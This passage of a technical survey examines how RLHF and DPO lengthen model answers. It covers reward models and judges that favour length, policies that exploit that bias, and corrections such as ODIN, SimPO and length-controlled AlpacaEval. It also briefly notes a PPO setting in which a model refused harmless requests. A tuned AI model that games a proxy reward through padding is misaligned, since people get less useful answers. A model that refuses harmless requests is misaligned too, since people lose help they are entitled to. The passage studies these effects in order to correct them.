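The 2.0% for WebGPT is based on few comparable answers, because the SFT and PPO lengths barely overlap. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the tuned answers closer to their original length. The share rose to 15.1%, still a small part of the gain. Stack's larger share may reflect the length limit, since its SFT answers were already close to it and PPO had little room to raise reward by lengthening them. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that technical answers depend more on features other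 than length.

The bucket analysis attributes to length the effects of everything that changes along with it. If the reward model scores a longer answer higher because it covers two more relevant points, the analysis counts that gain as an effect of length. It shows how the reward rose but not whether the longer answers were worse.

### PPO with length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues next removed the reward model altogether and ran PPO with the reward

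R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

where len(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target length. The reward peaks at 1 when an answer hits the target and falls in proportion to the distance from it, so with a target of 156 an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a control, the team sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives mean length in tokens and the win rate over a single SFT answer, as judged by AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built from OpenAI models.

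| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with length reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| PPO with length reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length reward carries no information about the question, yet it matched the learned reward to within 2 percentage points on every dataset. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers were longer than those of the model trained on length but did no better than chance, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain the result on those datasets. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty makes the difference. Repetitive padding is improbable under the SFT model and so incurs a high penalty, whereas more descriptive answers can reach the target length with a smaller one.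 Removing the penalty produced longer answers and a lower win rate on both WebGPT and RLCD.

This explanation fits Stack less well. More than half of the reward gain on Stack came from something other than length, but picking the longest SFT answer did almost as well as PPO in the judge's evaluation. The other qualities that the reward model scored highly on Stack seem to have done little to improve PPO's results in that evaluation.

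The learned rewards also predicted a higher win rate for the WebGPT model than it achieved with the simulated annotators. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer whose reward is 0.82 higher has about a 69% chance of being chosen, but the annotators chose the WebGPT model's answers 58% of the time. The comparison is rough because reward gaps vary from prompt to prompt and the simulated annotators differ from the people who labelled WebGPT.

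### How reward models come to favour length

The preference data lean only slightly towards longer answers, which are preferred in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models depended on length much more heavily than the preferences did. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Because these answers share a prompt, the correlation cannot come from some questions needing longer answers than others.

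WebGPT has the smallest length imbalance and the strongest correlation between length and reward. Its reward model was also the least accurate, ranking 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Always choosing the longer answer would have been only about 6 percentage points less accurate on WebGPT. This suggests that a reward model relies on length when it can learn little else from the data.

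Singhal and colleagues trained the reward models for five epochs and recorded, for each training pair, the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. They averaged this difference over the last four epochs and called it the model's confidence. For most pairs it stayed near zero, meaning that the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. They then grouped the pairs by confidence and counted how often the preferred answer was longer. It was usually the longer one in pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence, but usually not in pairs that the model confidently got wrong. This trend was clearest on WebGPT.

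Singhal and colleagues infer that a small set of "easy" examples, in which length predicts the preferred answer, dominates what the reward model learns. The evidence fits this account but does not establish it, because any model that ranks by length, whatever the cause, will be confidently right when the longer answer was preferred and confidently wrong when it was not. Training on only low-confidence pairs, about half the data, tested the account more directly. It lowered the correlation on all three datasets, though only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, and reduced accuracy on all three.

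The scores of a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness preference data had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because a brief refusal is often the harmless reply. PPO against this reward model did not lengthen the answers, so the growth in the main experiments depended on which answers the reward model scored highly, not on PPO alone. Reward models based on the larger LLaMA-2 13B were only marginally more accurate, so the length bias is unlikely to be specific to 7-billion-parameter models, though a modest increase in size is a weak test of that.

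### Which interventions worked

Four changes to the PPO stage reduced length in some settings but never brought it down to the SFT level. Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient, normalised the reward by its running mean and standard deviation, left out answers above a length threshold, and added a length penalty, (1 − len(y)/N)σ, to the reward, where N is a target length and σ the standard deviation of recent rewards. On WebGPT, normalising the reward gave answers averaging 128 tokens, compared with 230 for ordinary PPO, and the shorter answers were judged about as good, with a win rate of 49%. Training failed with the length penalty on WebGPT and Stack, and with long answers left out on Stack and RLCD. Every run that did train ended with a lower reward than ordinary PPO.

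Changes to the reward model's training data had more varied effects. For length balancing, the team discarded pairs until the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one at each size of length difference. For data augmentation, they added pairs that ranked an answer to the right prompt, even one that labellers had rejected, above a good answer to a different prompt. The table gives each reward model's accuracy and its correlation with length.

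| Reward model's training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| With mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing worked best on Stack. PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model and 257 for ordinary PPO. These shorter answers beat those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, which probably lowered this win rate. Some of the advantage may have come from the length limit, which left many of the ordinary PPO answers unfinished.

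The success did not carry over to the other datasets. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though the data no longer favoured longer answers, and the tuned model won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Adding mismatched answers was the only change that reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. It gave a win rate of 58% on Stack, but the answers were 256 tokens long, and on RLCD the answers were longer than those from ordinary PPO.

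### Whether longer answers are more informative

People may prefer longer answers because they contain more information. *A Long Way to Go* acknowledges that length may be legitimate to optimise. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis of model judges that splits a win rate into desirability, which is independent of length, and information mass, which depends on it. According to that analysis, longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. If so, a judge or reward model that favours them may be responding to content.

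Two examples from Singhal and colleagues show that a longer answer can be better or can add little. Asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the SFT model chose paper and plastic cups, while the tuned model correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and gave reasons, one of them wrong. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave a one-sentence answer about muscle memory. The tuned model made much the same point in its first sentence, then added six more that contributed little and weakened the explanation by concluding that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

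The win rates cannot show how common each case is, because no person judged any of these outputs. The argument that longer answers are more informative still does not justify the learned rewards. If longer answers deserved their higher scores, a reward model should have guided PPO better than a formula that only counts tokens, but it did not on these datasets.

A stricter test varies length while holding correctness fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another*. For each problem, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, then had a language model expand the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words before expansion and 477 after, and the incorrect ones averaged 184. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or long. None of the five reward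 models they tested did so. An older one, based on the DeBERTa language model, was at chance when the correct answer was short but usually chose it when it was long.

### Reward models that separate length from quality

The most direct response to Singhal and colleagues came a few months later. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two output layers, or heads, on top of the same network, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The sum of the two scores must predict which answer people preferred. An additional loss,

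|ρ(r_Q, len)| − ρ(r_L, len)

where ρ is the correlation within a training batch, pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards perfect correlation. A further term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles. After training, the length head has no further use, and reinforcement learning uses the quality score alone.

On the OpenAssistant dataset, this reduced the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues also split the test pairs by which answer was longer. When people had preferred the longer answer, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. When they had preferred the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, so the corrected reward model still scored the longer answer higher in most of these pairs, even with a correlation near zero.

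The tuned models still improved. Chen and colleagues trained many versions of Vicuna-7B, an SFT model, under different settings and compared their GPT-4 ratings at each average response length. From about 210 tokens upwards, models trained with the quality head scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, including those with a length penalty. Eight students compared answers from models of matched length and also preferred the models trained with the quality head. The students' guidelines listed brevity as a criterion, but matching the lengths limits how much that could have favoured either group of models.

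Later reward models are still biased toward length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between reward and length for an ordinary reward model trained on Skywork, a more recent preference dataset. The proposed correction lowered the correlation only to 0.468, the best result among the methods compared. Training against a reward model can also still lengthen answers quickly. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of demanding prompts, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward kept the average at 1,178, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

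Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, changed the weight of each training pair instead of discarding pairs. They used RM-Bench, a test with correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in the Easy split, and the incorrect answer has it in the Hard split. For each training pair, they estimated how extra weight would change the reward model's loss on each split. They then solved for weights that should improve performance on the Hard split while worsening it on the Easy split, and retrained on the reweighted data.

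| Gemma 2 9B reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| New weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, and the reward model no longer preferred the wrong answer in most cases where that answer had the richer style. Because RM-Bench was both the target and the measure of success, the small loss on RewardBench 2, a separate test, is a more independent check on overall quality. With the new weights, performance also collapsed on prompts that sound unsafe but deserve an answer, which Wang and colleagues traced to a small class of training pairs. Their method needs no new labels, whereas the strongest alternative they cite used 26 million curated pairs.

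Another approach changes what the reward model measures. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses a model to reconstruct the instruction from the answer, and the reward is the similarity between the reconstruction and the original. Off-topic padding should make the reconstruction worse. The paper reports no matching rise in length under GRPO, but its benchmarks all had verifiable answers, which is an easier setting than open-ended advice.

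Length can also grow for reasons unrelated to the reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on reinforcement learning, describes runs in which answers kept getting longer after correctness had levelled off. It traces the problem to how the training loss averages over tokens, which correcting the reward model would not change. It recommends a different average, with a hard cap on length as a backstop.

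### Overcorrection and substitution

Some recent reward models have the opposite bias. In Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, several newer models, trained on data curated against verbosity, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was long, and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above it. Fein and colleagues corrected both kinds of error by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long correct answers from short ones, and removing that component before the final score. On RewardBench 2, this lowered the DeBERTa model's correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised one newer model's slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. That newer model had penalised verbosity despite a positive correlation overall, so a raw correlation with length is a poor measure of bias when better answers also tend to be longer.

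*BiasReducer* (2026) likewise leaves most of the reward model untouched, editing only its final layer and choosing which attributes to correct for each new dataset. A simpler correction, listed among earlier methods in *CoLD* (2025), subtracts the average reward of answers of similar length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newest models then favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction. Best-of-N selection and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt matters more for what the tuned model learns.

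Lamparth and colleagues also found that a length penalty can reduce one fault while introducing another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted an amount proportional to length from the reward. As they strengthened the penalty, mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, accuracy dropped from 56% to 41%, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Runs without the penalty showed neither change. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the shift to a reward that favours confident wording, so that dropping hedges raises the score and also reduces the length penalty. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but the loss of accuracy might also come from cutting useful reasoning. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference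 learning, and none reported enough about the tuned model's other behaviour to rule out that the correction had introduced a new fault.

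## Response length under DPO and its alternatives

PPO lengthened answers by searching for text that a reward model scored highly. DPO also lengthened them, although it has no separate reward model and, in its basic form, learns from a fixed set of answer pairs without sampling new answers during training. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the tuned model's answers grew to about twice the length of those in the pairs.

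### Growth beyond the training answers

Park and colleagues tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences: Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues. After one epoch of SFT, they ran DPO with β set to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5, then sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts. In the dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Preferred answers were therefore only 5% and 8% longer, far too little to explain a doubling in the length of the model's answers. Smaller values of β, which tie the model less closely to its starting point, gave longer answers.

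Most of the growth in length came early. In a dialogue run with β = 0.1, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The GPT-4-judged win rate peaked at the same point, and further training only increased length and KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that models trained with DPO quickly learn to write longer answers, which GPT-4 also favours, and then fail to learn subtler qualities.

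Researchers have concluded that DPO exploits length much as PPO does, by extrapolating beyond its training data. DPO's implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), can be computed for any answer. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers that the tuned models wrote.

That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. When a model scores its own samples, the average log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. The implicit reward sums these log-ratios, so longer samples tend to have higher rewards after almost any training that changes the model, even if the training had nothing to do with length. The doubling itself does not depend on this analysis.

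### A reward summed over tokens

The DPO loss is

L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so each log-ratio is a sum:

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t log(π(y_t|x,y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x,y_<t))

Suppose β = 0.1 and training makes every token of a preferred answer 5% more likely. A 100-token answer then gains an implicit reward of 0.49, and a 200-token answer gains 0.98. The loss depends only on the total reward of each answer, so a small change to every token of a long answer lowers the loss as much as a larger change to every token of a short one.

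The same is true of rejected answers, where a long text has more tokens to make less likely. Summation therefore amplifies the influence of long answers, both preferred and rejected, and the direction of the effect depends on the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, argues in terms of gradients that the update encourages verbosity if preferred answers are systematically longer.

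Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the loss lengthens answers even without such a lean. They differentiate it with respect to the probability of each answer and find that the derivative is larger for the less probable answer, which is nearly always the longer one. When the preferred answer is longer, training should therefore mainly raise its probability. When the preferred answer is shorter, training should mainly lower the probability of the long rejected answer, which need not make short answers more likely. However, the two derivatives are equal in size when taken with respect to log-probabilities, which are what the loss contains. The derivatives alone therefore do not establish that training has this effect, though it may.

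### Subtracting a length penalty

Park and colleagues correct for length by changing the objective from which DPO follows. They replace the reward r(x,y) with r(x,y) − α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens and α sets the price of each one. The optimal model becomes

π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − α|y|)/β)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) + α|y|

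As before, Z(x) cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards, but the length terms remain and add α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the quantity inside σ in the loss.

It may seem odd that penalising length adds a bonus for long preferred answers. The bonus means that length already explains part of the labeller's choice, which leaves less for the model to learn. Take α = 0.01, a preferred answer of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100. Length supplies 1 unit of margin before the model has learned anything. The size of the update is proportional to σ(−margin), and at the start of training the rest of the margin is zero:

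| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Length term | Weight in DPO | Weight with length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 100 tokens | +1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 100 tokens | 100 tokens | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens | 200 tokens | −1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

A pair in which the shorter answer was preferred now counts 2.7 times as much as one in which the longer answer was. Preferred answers in the dialogue data are on average only 4 tokens longer than rejected ones, so the length term averages just 0.04. But answer lengths vary widely, and the term can be much larger for a single pair. At the theoretical optimum with β = 0.1, the penalty divides the odds of an answer that is 100 tokens longer but equally good by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training stopped far short of that optimum, since the regularised models still wrote slightly longer answers than the SFT model.

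At a given β, the penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate. Models trained with the penalty and a small β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with β = 0.5, but won up to 20% more often on dialogue and 15% more often on summaries. A large β also keeps answers short, but it limits every other change too.

A length penalty can remove padding from a response, but it doesn't check the response's claims, as one of the paper's examples shows. Asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck, the SFT model answered "No." The DPO model wrote a paragraph that digressed into buying a driver's manual and the environmental benefits of less plastic packaging. The regularised model gave only two sentences, but they stated as fact that drivers need at least 2.5 years' experience.

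How much longer answers get also depends on the model and the data. When Park and colleagues tuned Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on comparisons made by GPT-4, answers grew only from 252 tokens to 276. The length penalty cut that to 269 with almost no change in quality scores.

The developer still has to choose α. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) instead estimates the correction from the annotators' votes. It counts an answer as long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner, and uses a parameter θ for how much an annotator favours long answers. It adds θ to the margin when only the preferred answer is long and subtracts θ when only the rejected answer is. On MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgements from 227 identified annotators, this removed about half of DPO's lengthening with no loss in judged quality.

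Ferrara and colleagues also prove that one cannot tell from votes how much of a shared preference for length is bias and how much is right. Raising the reward of every long answer and lowering every annotator's θ by the same amount leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so one can learn from them only which annotators favour length more than others. The same problem affects α. By default, the method keeps long answers about as common as under the reference model, but a developer can choose a different target.

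### Averaging over tokens

Another approach removes the sum. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability per token as the reward and drop the reference model altogether:

L = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)]

The constant γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the rejected one. Suppose a preferred answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and a rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. The rejected answer has a much higher total (−120 against −200), even though the preferred answer's average is higher by 0.2. Without dividing by length, training would have to raise the probabilities of the longer answer until its total matched that of the shorter one.

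Length affects DPO's reward less than it would affect a plain sum of log-probabilities, because a long answer also has a low probability under the reference model, and taking the ratio of the two probabilities partly cancels the effect of length. On held-out answers, Meng and colleagues found a rank correlation between length and average log-probability of 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

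They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B from two starting points each, an SFT model of their own ("Base") and the developer's released chat model ("Instruct"). The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with length penalty | SimPO | SimPO without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 11.9% |
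| Mistral Instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 Base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% | not tested |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | not tested |

Removing the average from SimPO was the most damaging change Meng and colleagues tried and led to long, repetitive text. Averaging usually shortened SimPO's answers, by up to 25%. Park and colleagues' length penalty did slightly better than ordinary DPO in three of the four settings and slightly worse in the other.

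Yet SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four settings, by up to 26% on AlpacaEval 2, and marginally shorter for Llama 3 Instruct. Meng and colleagues argue that length does not explain SimPO's success, because its win rate is higher with the length correction than without it. The corrected win rate was higher in three of the four settings, but for Mistral Instruct it was 32.1%, compared with a raw rate of 34.8%.

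Averaging makes the reward neutral to length without penalising long answers, so the model can still learn to write detailed answers if labellers preferred them. The change in length also depends on the starting model. DPO and SimPO slightly shortened the answers of Llama 3 Instruct, which were already long, while SimPO lengthened those of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google, by 17%.

Liu, Bai and colleagues propose a compromise between summing and averaging token log-probabilities. They count every token in full up to the length of the shorter answer, then multiply the log-probabilities of the longer answer's extra tokens by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a factor of 0 ignores those extra tokens. On Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models, they report answers 10–40% shorter and scores better than DPO's.

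Length normalisation does not help every method. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that gives some tokens more weight than others. When its developers added length normalisation, scores fell markedly on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two sets of test questions whose answers are graded by language models. Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard may favour long answers, since it had no length correction in their experiments. Part of the drop on Arena-Hard could therefore reflect shorter answers rather than worse ones.

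### PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same data

Comparisons between methods often mix the effect of the algorithm with that of the training data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by tuning the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B on the same preference data with four methods: PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. The data combined about 9,700 general instructions with 10,800 examples about safety.

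A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, compared each answer with a reference and judged whether it was at least as concise. These are the percentages that passed, at a sampling temperature of 1:

| Test set | SFT | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (same source as training) | 61 | 62 | 43 | 40 | 62 |
| AlpacaEval | 49 | 56 | 26 | 32 | 44 |
| Sequential instructions | 58 | 55 | 30 | 38 | 53 |
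| Reddit summaries | 53 | 54 | 53 | 53 | 53 |

DPO and KTO were clearly less concise than SFT on the three instruction sets. PPO was more concise on AlpacaEval, but elsewhere it differed from SFT by 3 points or less. ORPO stayed closest to SFT overall, especially at a temperature of 0.1, which Janiak and colleagues attribute to its imitation term. On summaries, where the task itself calls for brevity, the methods were almost indistinguishable. (At a temperature of 0.1 the paper gives two incompatible sets of conciseness figures for PPO, one of which would make it the least concise method. At a temperature of 1 its figures agree.)

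The conciseness scores are a rough guide to length. The judge rated whether an answer was specific and free of unnecessary information, not how many tokens it used. Human annotators agreed with the judge on only 63.2% of conciseness ratings, compared with 77.6% for factuality and 84.8% for whether a refusal offered helpful alternatives. With two possible labels, guessing could produce about 50% agreement. The 63.2% figure also does not directly measure the judge's accuracy on the tuned LLaMA models, because the annotators rated outputs from four other models. The gaps of about 20 points for DPO and KTO are more credible than the small gaps for PPO.

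Earlier PPO models trained on AlpacaFarm data had become much more verbose. Janiak and colleagues' models did not, and they suggest this is because the safety examples gave the models something other than length to learn from. This explanation is plausible because Singhal and colleagues found that a harmlessness reward model favoured short answers.

But another result from Janiak and colleagues is evidence against this explanation. When they used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT answers, the chosen answers were much less concise than typical SFT answers. The pass rate for conciseness fell from 49% to 34% on AlpacaEval and from 53% to 12% on summaries. The reward model evidently still scored wordier text higher, despite the safety data in its training set. DPO and KTO also trained on the same safety examples and still became less concise. A more likely reason for PPO's brevity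 is the KL penalty, which was set to keep the divergence below 6 because the model refused harmless requests at higher values.

On harmful requests, DPO scored highest for explaining the danger or offering a safer alternative, which Janiak and colleagues link to its longer answers. DPO also complied with fewer such requests. On BeaverTails, a safety test set from outside the training data, the false acceptance rate at a temperature of 0.1 was 0.579 for SFT, 0.180 for PPO and 0.126 for DPO. The SFT model was not trained on safety data, so these drops reflect both the tuning method and the added safety examples.

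Most of the methods also reduced variety among answers to the same prompt. At a temperature of 1, DPO and KTO had lower embedding-based diversity than SFT on all four test sets, and PPO had lower diversity on two, while ORPO's was slightly higher on all four. ORPO's answers were also about as concise as SFT's, while DPO's and KTO's were less concise.

### Length in recent training recipes

Several recent recipes build the per-token average into DPO while keeping the reference model. The implicit reward becomes

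r(x,y) = (1/|y|) Σ_t log(π(y_t|x,y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x,y_<t))

*Limite 1B* (2026), a language model's technical report, adopts this version because the gap in summed reward between two answers of different lengths partly reflects length rather than quality. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses it to compare preference datasets on eight open models, following advice from the developers of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. That paper also calls DPO "inherently length-normalized", but this is true only of the averaged loss, not the original DPO loss.

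Dividing by length changes the meaning of β in DPO. *Limite 1B* sets β to 5, as does *When Data is the Algorithm* for all but one model, whereas 0.1 is a common value for the summed loss. With β at 5, each token has a weight of 5/50, or 0.1, in a 50-token answer and 0.01 in a 500-token answer. Averaged DPO therefore responds less to a given change in one token when the answer is long.

Although averaged DPO corrects the loss for length, it can still produce much longer answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints two replies to a question about what RLHF is. The SFT version of Tülu 3 70B wrote about 280 words in four paragraphs of prose. The version after length-controlled DPO wrote about 550 words, with numbered points, bold headings, and lists of applications and challenges. Lambert notes that the two replies contain similar information. This is a single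 example, so it does not show the average effect.

Lambert thinks answers get longer because people who compare them quickly often find the longer one more thorough or trustworthy, and training matches the average taste of many labellers. He does not treat all added length as a fault. Starling Beta, a chat model from 2024, wrote longer answers after PPO but also rose 10 places in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes.

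The choice of labeller can also affect response length under the same algorithm. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on pairs ranked by GPT-4o with DPO on pairs ranked by the size of the model that wrote each answer. Training on GPT-4o's rankings gave answers about 200 characters longer on average. The researchers suspect the cause was GPT-4o's preference for long answers.

Developers can also limit verbosity when they choose which version of a model to release. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 team trained the model extensively for chat but chose a checkpoint with better results in mathematics, coding and reasoning over the one that model judges rated highest in conversation.

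## Correcting evaluations for answer length

Most of the win rates in the experiments on response length came from language model judges, and a judge that favours long answers inflates the score of any tuning method that lengthens them. Developers can also lengthen answers deliberately, as Singhal and colleagues did when they ran PPO with a reward that only counted tokens. One remedy is to keep the judge and correct its verdicts afterwards, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* for the benchmark on which Meng and colleagues compared DPO with SimPO.

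In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. A judge, also running on GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because people had shown similar biases to the judge's in the data the developers analysed. Dubois and colleagues report that once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's biases to a degree that human biases would probably not have allowed.

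### What a request for detail did to the score

Dubois and colleagues measured the problem by asking several models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table gives the win rate for each prompt, in per cent, before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
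| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

One added sentence moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate across a range of 41 points. The correction reduced that range to 10 points and almost eliminated Mixtral's. Claude 2.1's range fell only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues summarise the change with a normalised standard deviation, which fell from about 25% to 10%. That measure looks better than the ranges partly because the correction raised the weaker models' scores, so the same swing became a smaller share of those scores. Some swing should remain even after correction, since a model that tries to be brief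 may leave out something useful.

### The regression

The corrected score is an estimate of what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers m is

σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

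where σ is the logistic function from the reward model's loss. The difference θ_m − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, Δ is the length of m's answer minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of this difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is about two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, further length hardly changes the prediction. The last term allows for instructions of different difficulty γ_x, to which some models are more sensitive than others.

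Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then hold these fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the scores of the old ones. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

corrected win rate = 100 · average over x of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x)

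The corrected score can still be read as a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 60% into 40%. Most other length corrections, such as dividing by length, do not have these properties.

Correcting for length can turn a win into a loss, as this example of a hypothetical model evaluated on three instructions shows. Let θ_m − θ_b = −0.4, φ = 1 and s = 100 words.

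| Extra words | Length term | Difficulty term | Predicted win rate | With length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.96 | +0.3 | 70% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0 | 59% | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 33% | 33% |
| **Average** | | | **54%** | **40%** |

The model beats the baseline overall only because it writes longer answers to two of the three instructions. The regression predicts that it would lose on all three if the answers were equally long.

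The estimate of φ depends on comparing instructions on which a model wrote much more than the baseline with instructions on which it did not. If the model wrote more when it had more useful content to add, φ will include some of the value of that content. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, a prediction at equal length extrapolates beyond the data.

### Agreement with human rankings

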